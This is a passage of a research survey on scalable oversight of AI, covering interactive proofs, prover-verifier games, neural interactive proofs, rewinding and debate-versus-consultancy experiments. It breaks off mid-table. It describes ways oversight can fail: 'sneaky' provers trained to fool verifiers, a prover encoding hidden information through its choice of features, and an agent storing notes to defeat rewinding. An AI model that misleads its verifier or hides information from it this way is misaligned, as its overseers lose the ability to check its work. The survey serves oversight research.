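In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, the prover commits to two polynomials, $G$ for the questions and $F$ for the answers. It proves that the computation ends in "yes" if question $i$ is $G(i)$ and its answer is $F(i)$. The verifier then picks a random number $u$, and the prover reveals $G(u)$ and $F(u)$. The verifier queries the oracle once, at $G(u)$, and accepts if the answer is $F(u)$. For a computation of $S$ steps and an oracle of degree $k$, a false $F$ passes this check for at most $Sk$ values of $u$. With a million steps, degree 100 and $2^{128}$ possible values of $u$, a false $F$ passes with probability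 below $10^{-30}$.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Barbara and colleagues, because that theorem relies on changing one answer without changing the others, and no one can change a low-degree oracle in just one place. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, had already used such oracles in cryptography.

Human judgment has no known structure of this kind, whereas a database does in the sense that some low-degree polynomial always agrees with all its entries. But the verifier queries the polynomial once, at a random point that usually isn't an entry, and computing its value there generally requires a pass through the whole database. Someone the verifier trusts has to do that computation. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

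### Robustness compared with stability

Robustness is closely related to the stability that recent debate protocols require. Li and colleagues show that robustness is the special case of bounded fractional block sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight. If a result is 5%-robust, checking answers uniformly at random gives a sensitivity of at most about $1/0.05 = 20$.

Unequal weights can make a large difference. In the example of 99 papers, Alice says 66 support her assumption, and at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false to reverse the majority. Suppose her conclusion also requires one key theorem to be true. The verifier now has 100 answers to consider, and if the one about the theorem is the only false one, a uniform random check finds it 1% of the time. A debater using the best weights gives the theorem a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers a weight of $1/17$, for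 a total of about 4.9, so it picks the theorem about 20% of the time. If the theorem is true but 17 of the answers about papers are false, the debater has the same 20% chance of picking one of those.

The debate protocol also measures sensitivity only at the particular answers Alice gives, so she can use a majority vote as long as the vote on those answers isn't close. Robustness would require that the vote not be close on any input.

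Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the two frameworks as incomparable. In their framework, the parties agree on a rule for combining subclaims, and Alice divides up each claim as the debate proceeds. The single-prover protocols require a description of the whole computation at the start, and the prover must carry it all out, as in doubly-efficient debate.

Because the verifier needs a full description, the protocols also can't handle tasks that people don't know how to do. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limitation, so this limitation is not a reason to keep the second prover. Chen and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem, along with experiments on which realistic tasks are robust and whether the protocols run efficiently in practice.

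### When predictions or judgments are wrong

All these protocols require an honest prover to predict people's answers exactly. A prover that predicts 99% of them correctly passes 90 checks in a row only 40% of the time. It would do worse in a debate by cross-examination. Its record of 10,000 answers would contain about 100 mistakes, and Bob could win by pointing to any one of them, even if the conclusion was right.

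Robustness can avoid this problem, because a record with 1% wrong answers still leads to the correct result. The verifier could make 450 random checks and accept the record if it finds at most ten mismatches. An honest prover with 1% errors would then pass more than 99% of the time, and a dishonest one with at least 5% false answers would pass less than 1% of the time. This takes five times as many questions as a test that allows no mismatches. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the prover and the verifier may get different results when they evaluate the same input.

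People can also make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that the theories of debate and of single-prover proofs both define correctness by human judgment. In their own framework, a person questions a language model about one claim and may carry out a check wrongly. For example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet $J$ requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random finds a conflict with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the model replies.

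Zhang and colleagues bound the chance of accepting a false claim, given limits on how often a check misses an error and how often the person makes a mistake. Each extra check lowers that chance but gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. Several small checks can still be better than one demanding check with the same total effort, if the small checks are sufficiently easier for the person to carry out. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations with a second language model as the verifier. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

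### Models that prove their own answers

The objection about human judgment doesn't apply when a program can check the result. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification program. A user can check each answer from such a self-proving model, whereas an accuracy figure is an average over many inputs and doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

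The soundness guarantee holds for every input and every prover, so the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer, even if someone has tampered with the model. Completeness holds only on average over the inputs the model is likely to get, because training may leave the model unable to prove some correct answers.

The test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and a short proof consists of two facts: 6 divides both numbers, and $6 = 3\times 30 - 84$. The second fact means that any number dividing both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A verifier can check this with only a few multiplications and a subtraction.

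Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. MIT lecture slides on the work describe two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own conversations and learns from whether the verifier accepts them.

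Someone still has to design a proof system for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that self-proving models depend on a hand-written verifier, as does earlier work on proofs about learned models.

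## Neural interactive proofs: trained networks with one prover and with two

Writing a verifier by hand requires a precise definition of a correct answer. The greatest common divisor has such a definition, but many programming tasks are described only in ordinary language. *Neural Interactive Proofs* studies verifiers that are themselves neural networks. The verifier starts with labelled examples, such as programs marked correct or faulty, and has to learn which questions to ask a prover and how much to trust the replies.

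Researchers can rarely prove that a learned protocol is sound, so they usually measure the verifier's errors on the inputs and provers they try. The result also depends on what the training rewards, and some rewards that seem sensible teach the verifier to ignore the prover.

### One prover that always argues for "yes"

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier with a single prover. The prover sends one message about a yes-or-no question, and the verifier gives a probability $p$ that the answer is "yes". The verifier is trained to minimize a loss of $-\log p$ if the correct answer is "yes" and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is "no". The prover's loss is always $-\log p$, so training rewards it for convincing the verifier that the answer is "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

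The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first and half the claims are true. If its messages reveal which claims are true, the verifier might learn to assign a probability of 99% to true claims and 1% to false ones, and the prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the messages contain no information, the verifier can do no better than assign 50% to every claim, and the prover's loss is about 0.7. The prover therefore does best by sending noise, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

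If the prover and verifier commit at the same time, a good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the protocols with perfect completeness and soundness, provided that such a protocol exists. The verifier then has to choose a rule that holds up against the prover's best response, much as soundness requires.

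One test of the idea used 10-by-10 images of red and blue squares, each containing one small plus sign. The verifier had to identify the colour of the plus but could look at only part of the image, so it needed the prover to point to the plus. It learned to treat the prover's message as a location and check what was there. When the claim was false, the prover pointed to the patch that looked most like a plus of the claimed colour.

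High accuracy during training would not have shown that this protocol was sound, because the verifier might have been relying on an accidental pattern in the prover's behaviour. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also used an optimiser to search directly for messages that would make the verifier answer "yes". The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct, was 100% in the first test and 99% in the second. A verifier trained with a prover that only helped had no defence against either attack.

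### A helpful prover and a hostile one

The two roles can also go to separate provers. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) has a helpful prover, Merlin, a hostile prover, Morgana, and a verifier, Arthur. Each prover selects a small part of the input, such as a few pixels of an image. Merlin tries to make Arthur name the right class, and Morgana tries to make him name a wrong one. Arthur sees one selection but isn't told which prover made it, and he may answer "Don't know".

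They aim to ensure that the selected part explains the classification. Suppose each image shows a boat or an island, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could show Arthur a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, even though neither sea nor sky distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana can exploit this code by showing him the sky in a picture of a boat, so that he answers "island". Arthur then learns to answer "Don't know" to sea and sky, and Merlin has to show him part of the boat.

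Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a bound on the precision of Merlin's selections. Here precision means the probability that another image containing the same selected part belongs to the same class. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana gets a wrong one, each taken for the class where it is higher. Then

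$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

$B$ measures how unequal the two classes are in size, and $\alpha$ is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on images where she could use one of his selections. With $\epsilon_c = 5\%$, $\epsilon_s = 2\%$ and the other quantities equal to 1, precision is at least 93%. If Morgana is only a tenth as successful as Merlin, the guarantee falls to 78% for the same measurements, because her failures are weaker evidence that Arthur is hard to fool. The hostile prover therefore has to be comparable in strength to the helpful one, though it doesn't have to be perfect.

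The remaining quantity, $\kappa$, accounts for datasets in which features can indicate a class collectively but not individually. For example, a dataset might have two classes of seven images each. In one class, six images each show a different fish and the seventh shows six different fruits. In the other, six images each show one of those fruits and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin can use any fish to indicate the first class and any fruit to indicate the second, and this code fails on only 2 of the 14 images. But each particular fish appears once in each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class. Here $\kappa = 6$. Nobody has a practical way to calculate $\kappa$ for a large dataset, so the guarantee rests on the assumption that it is small.

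In one test, Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to train a system to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin sent the "education" entry for men and the "working hours" entry for women, and Arthur read the choice of entry as a code for sex. When the training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to revealing sex directly. Under a heavier penalty he hid it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the system no longer succeeded in discriminating.

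On pairs of handwritten digits, the bound never exceeded the measured precision, although it was loose when Merlin could show only a few pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the method by having the provers select from encoded concepts.

### Training language models to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the single-prover game to language models. They instructed one model to be either "helpful", writing correct solutions to school mathematics problems, or "sneaky", writing wrong ones that looked right. They trained a much smaller model to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones, and trained the two models in alternating rounds. They also proved a version of the result about verifier-led Stackelberg equilibria for this game.

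As the rounds went on, the prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful solutions. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing budget worked well, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

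The solutions were easier to check than those of a model trained only for correctness, but Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that 60% of them were correct, compared with 80% for the other model. They avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their tests with small models, 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct, compared with 57.0% of the originals and 22.3% of the solutions from their version of the older method. They suspect that the older method did badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing the proof. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

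### One framework for all the protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day describe these games in a common framework that specifies who sends messages, who can read them and what each network is trained to achieve. They also add new protocols, including one with two isolated provers. The table lists the class of problems that each protocol could decide if the provers had unlimited computing power and the verifier ran in polynomial time.

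| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message (Anil and colleagues) | 1, arguing for "yes" | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier (Wäldchen and colleagues) | 2, one helpful and one hostile | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2, competing | any number | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1, arguing for "yes" | any number | PSPACE |
| Neural proof with isolated provers | 2, both arguing for "yes" | any number | NEXP |

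The last two protocols also have zero-knowledge versions with two extra verifier networks. One is trained to extract more than the answer from the prover, and the other is trained to imitate the resulting conversation without the prover's help. A closer imitation means the prover has revealed less beyond the answer.

Hammond and Adam-Day designed new losses because of a weakness in the single-message game. The result of Anil and colleagues assumes a protocol that never accepts a false claim, whereas interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing a small chance of error. Once errors are possible, the best strategies for the game need not form a valid proof system. In a counterexample, one true claim comes up so often that the verifier minimises its average loss by accepting nearly everything, including false claims.

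Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use the worst case instead of the average. Let $\epsilon_c$ now be the highest probability that the verifier rejects any true claim, and $\epsilon_s$ the highest probability that it accepts any false one, given the strategies of both players. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{verifier}} = \epsilon_c + \epsilon_s, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{prover}} = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_s.$$

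The verifier's objective is to keep both errors small. The prover's objective is to make the verifier accept every input, which means a small $\epsilon_c$ and a large $\epsilon_s$.

Here, a proof system counts as valid if $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$ whatever a dishonest prover does. This is a low bar, but it rules out a verifier that ignores the prover and the claim. If such a verifier accepts 30% of the time, it rejects true claims with probability $\epsilon_c = 0.7$ and accepts false ones with probability $\epsilon_s = 0.3$. These errors sum to 1, as they would for any other acceptance rate.

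The main theorem is that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. "Approximate" here means that the verifier may fall short of its best possible loss by any amount that keeps the total below 1, so the theorem comes close to restating the definition of validity in the language of games. It is still useful because it shows which losses to train with and that the verifier has to lead, but it doesn't show that training will reach such an equilibrium.

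With two isolated provers, each has the same loss as the prover in the single-prover case. The theorem then holds for correlated Stackelberg equilibria, where the provers can coordinate through a shared random signal, like the tape in the 1988 protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues. Because their losses are identical, the proof treats the pair as one player whose two parts cannot communicate. A valid verifier must withstand every joint strategy the provers could plan.

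In debate, each prover instead tries to raise the probability that the verifier sides with it, and the verifier tries to side with the correct answer.

### Training for the worst case

A verifier that is always wrong on one input in a hundred has an average loss of 0.01, but its worst-case loss is 1. The average is much easier to reduce, because every training example contributes to it. The worst case may depend on an input that never appears in training. If a prover can fool the verifier on one input in a million, a random set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of including such an input.

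Reducing the average loss is enough under two conditions. The worst error on the training examples must be close to the worst error on all possible inputs, and a verifier with a low average loss must also have a nearly optimal worst error on the training examples. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this can happen when similar inputs always produce similar errors. Programs fit that condition poorly because changing one character can make a correct program faulty.

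Another approach adds an adversary that looks for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. The game with the adversary has the same equilibria, but the adversary must be able to produce any possible input and know the correct answer to each. That may be hard to arrange for the tasks where people need help with checking.

The verifier must also account for how the prover will respond when the verifier changes its strategy. One method updates the prover more quickly than the verifier, so that the prover has nearly adapted before the verifier changes again. Accounting for the prover's response exactly requires calculations that are infeasible for large networks, but there are approximations that need less computation. Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the more advanced of these methods in their experiments, so the experiments test the protocols more directly than the theory.

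### Graphs: one prover does best

The first experiment used 10,000 pairs of graphs, each with 7 to 11 points. The provers argued that the two graphs were isomorphic, and the verifier had to decide whether they were. The verifier's network had fewer layers than the provers', which limited its ability to tell graphs apart by itself. The researchers trained the networks by reinforcement learning and repeated the training from ten random starting points.

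With a single prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Accuracy did not improve in the single-message game, in debate or with two isolated provers.

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, because a simple strategy works well with one prover. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for a matching point in the other. If the prover can find one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The single-message game rules out this strategy because the verifier never asks anything. Debate and isolated provers allow it, but it is harder to learn with several provers.

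The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, in which two isolated provers are at least as powerful as one. A verifier with two provers could ignore one and use the same strategy with the other, but training didn't produce that strategy. The theoretical advantage of a second prover also doesn't apply to this problem, because a single prover can write out the relabelling. Several rounds were useful in the experiment because each message could refer only to individual points.

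The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn how to question the prover.

### Finding bugs in programs

In the second experiment, which is closer to the problem that motivated the work, the verifier received a programming task and a Python program and had to decide whether the program was correct. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of coding problems with tests and human-written solutions. For each of 4,877 problems, the researchers took one correct solution and one in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The bugs typically changed about seven characters, and each made the program fail at least one test.

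The provers were copies of GPT-4o and the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024. The single prover and the two isolated provers argued that the program was correct whether or not it was. In debate, one prover argued for accepting the program and the other for rejecting it.

Training used eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the models held many conversations, and the researchers kept those that earned a model a reward. A verifier earned a reward for a correct verdict, and a prover earned one when the verifier gave the verdict the prover had argued for. The researchers then trained the original model again on all the conversations kept so far.

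Every protocol did somewhat better on new problems than a verifier trained alone. The single prover and the two isolated provers improved accuracy the most, by around 11% each, so adding the second prover made little difference on average.

The second prover made more difference on the hardest inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. A verifier that guessed at random would fail ten times in a row on only 1 case in 1,024, so most such cases reflect a consistent weakness. The verifier had the fewest of them with two isolated provers. This fits the idea that separate questioning exposes false claims that a single prover can defend, but the experiment doesn't show that it was the cause, because the verifier also had two sets of answers to learn from.

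The count measures worst-case performance across inputs, but only against the provers used in training. A prover trained afterwards to exploit this verifier, as in the tests by Anil and colleagues, might fool it more often.

### Why the debate verifier rejected too much

In debate, the verifier rejected many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day think the two sides had unequal tasks, because the prover arguing for rejection needs to point to only one faulty line, while its opponent has to defend every line. The verifier trained alone also tended to reject programs.

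Expert iteration made this worse because the verifier learns only from its correct verdicts. Suppose it accepts 20% of programs at random, and half the programs are correct. Its correct verdicts then include four rejections for every acceptance, and training on them teaches it to keep rejecting.

The researchers changed the training to correct this. At first, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in 80% of the conversations before training the verifier on them. They steadily reduced this share to zero during training. Every protocol then had fewer cases in which the verifier was always wrong, with an especially large improvement for debate. Average accuracy changed little, with some protocols improving and others getting worse.

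However, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, so part of the original 11% gain seems to come from how poorly the first scheme trained the verifier without a prover. The ranking of the protocols is also less certain than it first appears, since debate's weak result depended on the training method as well as the protocol.

The experiments cover only two tasks, and the models in the second experiment are far behind current ones. Hammond and Adam-Day did not train the language models with reinforcement learning, which would have been closer to the theory, or let provers choose which answer to defend. They also warn that the method trains a strong model to mislead a weaker one whenever the claim is false, and that this skill might also work on people.

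Several later projects keep the conversation between prover and verifier but drop either the training or the formal guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses ordinary language models in both roles, without training them for the game, and decides from their exchange whether to report an answer or abstain. It notes that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) trains a verifier for one fixed model, which doesn't prepare the verifier for a prover that adapts. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have used prover-verifier games mainly to train models, rather than to check each answer in use, as is done with self-proving models.

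### Keeping the provers apart

A developer who controls the computers can easily run two copies of a language model in separate conversations, but a user who reaches the provers over a network is less able to ensure that they are separate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) observes that a verifier cannot check whether two provers are independent, so any practical use of isolated provers requires some trust.

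A developer may not need a second copy at all. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, save the state of a single prover and return to it before each question:

1. The prover carries out the computation, including its predictions of human judgments, and prepares a long encoded record without sending it.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. To read an entry of the record, the verifier restores that state and asks for the entry.
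4. It checks that the entries fit a valid computation, and puts a small sample of the recorded questions to people.

The prover has no memory of the earlier questions, so its possible answers form a fixed table, like those of an isolated second prover. Barnes and colleagues used saved copies of a debater for a similar purpose.

The protocol applies to the robust computations that Chen and colleagues studied. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint in their simplest protocol, so soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the verifier can rewind it.

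Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier in place of human judgment. The largest computation called the classifier $2^{26}$ times (about 67 million), while the verifier typically called it about 76 times. The chance of accepting a false result was at most $2^{-40}$. So few checks are enough only if at least about 30% of the answers must be false before the result changes. Most of the examples of human judgment considered so far are much less robust than that. Because the verifier also had other work to do, it was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation called the classifier more than about seven million times.

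Rewinding fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. An AI agent with access to files or the internet could save a note about each question, read it after the rewind and adjust its next answer to match.

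## Debate against a single adviser, with models not trained for the game

Most experiments on debate instruct existing language models to argue, without training them for it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline. The judge chooses between two answers, one of them correct, and a coin flip decides which one the consultant must defend.

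The coin flip makes the consultant defend a false answer half the time, which represents a worst case for a model trained on human ratings. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that merely sound true. The coin flip also makes the comparison with debate fairer, because in both cases the judge starts with no reason to prefer either answer.

However, assigning the consultant's answer at random makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always accepts that answer will be right only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also checked which answers their consultant would have chosen for itself. It chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images, so a judge who always accepted its choice would have been right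 just as often. Zhang and colleagues note that consultancy resembles a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer in everyday use. But an everyday assistant doesn't pick its answers at random, so an advantage over consultancy doesn't show how much a second model would add to an ordinary assistant.

### When the debaters have a text the judge can't see

Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some experiments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument,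 and a second model picked the most persuasive. The table shows the percentage of answers the judges got right.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | people | 60 | 78 | 88 |

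Debate made no difference in the second row, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found that as they made the models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

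Both studies gave the judge about the same amount of text in each format, so extra text doesn't explain the advantage of debate. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits, and Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words. But one debater always has a reason to quote the passage that supports the right answer, while a consultant has that reason only half the time. When the judge can't see the story, this difference alone could account for much of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests, judges did better with the verified quotes alone than with the quotes and the arguments together. The comparison by Michael and colleagues is also weaker because they added consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over that time.

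### When the debaters are only more capable

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Some tasks involved a text hidden from the judge, but most consisted of questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the consultant, and four models of different strengths were the judges.

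Debate again beat consultancy, including on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. On those questions, though, judges were hardly more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Debate made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate, and did the same to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the model used for the debaters.

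One reason is that judges failed to use the debaters' arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had given the wrong verdict, and traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's own faulty reasoning. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

In these experiments the consultant and each debater had the same limit of 150 words per turn, so a debate gave the judge up to twice as much argument as a consultancy. The extra text probably mattered little, because one-round debates worked about as well as three-round debates. This also shows that rebuttal mattered little, since the debaters write their first statements at the same time and can't respond to each other in a one-round debate. The benefit apparently came from hearing a case for each answer.

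Kenton and colleagues also separately examined cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which they call open consultancy. In the corresponding open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and its opponent defends the other. In these open formats, debate no longer had an advantage in average accuracy. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On tasks without one, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did worse in debate.

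However, judges noticed much more often in a debate when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if the verdicts are used for training, because rewarding a model for a wrong answer reinforces the mistake.

### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the models choose their positions. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Two shorter versions leave out the speeches after the opening. The judge sees only the solution in one, and the solution and the critic's opening in the other.

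The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Programs can check the answers to both kinds of task. The judge sees the whole problem, so the hard part is checking the solution.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything. If 74% of the solutions are correct, a judge that does so is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.43. The table shows differences in macro-F1, in hundredths.

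| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Solution and critic's opening compared with solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 | +2.3 |

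Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs. Judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without debate. In the last two pairs, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, although the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to about 3 to 5 hundredths.

Two things distinguished the successful pairs. First, the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the last Qwen pair it was better by only 0.007. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at finding them, so that alone was not enough.

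Second, the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and found that, in the successful pairs, the judge had worked through the problem itself at least 78% of the time. The smaller gpt-oss model worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's statement instead of testing it. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

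In the successful pairs, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within 0.03 of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly and got labels of about the same quality. Debate is meant for cases where developers can't trust either model, but these critics could give their own verdicts, and nobody told them to mislead the judge. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from a stronger model's honest second opinion, but it doesn't test whether the judge could resist a dishonest one.

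### How much of the gain comes from the critic

Elasky and colleagues ran several more tests on the programming problems, mainly with the first pair in the table. These tests separate the critic's contribution from other differences between the formats.

- Extra computation: they replaced the critic with a second consultant, who solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. The score rose by 2.1 hundredths, which could be chance. In the weaker Qwen pair it fell by 5.6. More computation and more text were therefore no substitute for a critic, although the researchers did not repeat this test on the puzzles.
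- A weaker baseline: the original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. Without these instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while the debate score rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. About half of debate's original advantage had come from instructions that made the judge worse at consultancy.
- A stronger judge: when Qwen3.5-122B judged its own copies under the original instructions, consultancy scored 0.805 and debate 0.837. The advantage shrank to about 3 hundredths because the judge needed less help.
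- Rebuttals: the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the critic's opening. This held in all three successful pairs.

The comparison between the solution alone and the solution with the critic's opening is the best controlled, because the two differ only in the critic's statement. It still doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent, since the critic often agrees with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure for labelling answers that takes less compute, in which one model answers, another checks the answer once, and the judge sees both.

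### Human judges and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their opinion before and after each debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. One statement in each pair was true. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported research and then lost interest.

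Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, writing up to 100 words each per round. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one of the statements. The human judges were non-experts recruited online, and each took part in only one session. The analysis covered answers from 507 people across five experiments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

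Among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and then answered the question again, 38 were right beforehand (41.3%) and 53 were right afterwards (57.6%). In the consultancy group, 41 of 80 people were right beforehand (51.3%) and 39 afterwards (48.8%). The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the two groups' final scores differed by only about 9 percentage points, a gap that would often arise by chance with so few people. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started lower.

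Looking at who changed their minds gives better evidence that debate helped:

| | Began wrong and switched to the right answer | Began right and switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The consultant changed many people's minds, but about as often toward the wrong answer as toward the right one. Debate changed fewer minds, but a much larger share of those changes were toward the right answer. People's average confidence nevertheless rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

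Carro and colleagues then put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and combined their individual answers. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. In another experiment, people discussed the question after reading the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it).

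The model judges, by contrast, already knew most of the facts. To make them start with mistakes, the researchers ran a second version in which they told each model to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate.

| Judge | No belief assigned | True or false belief assigned |
|---|---|---|
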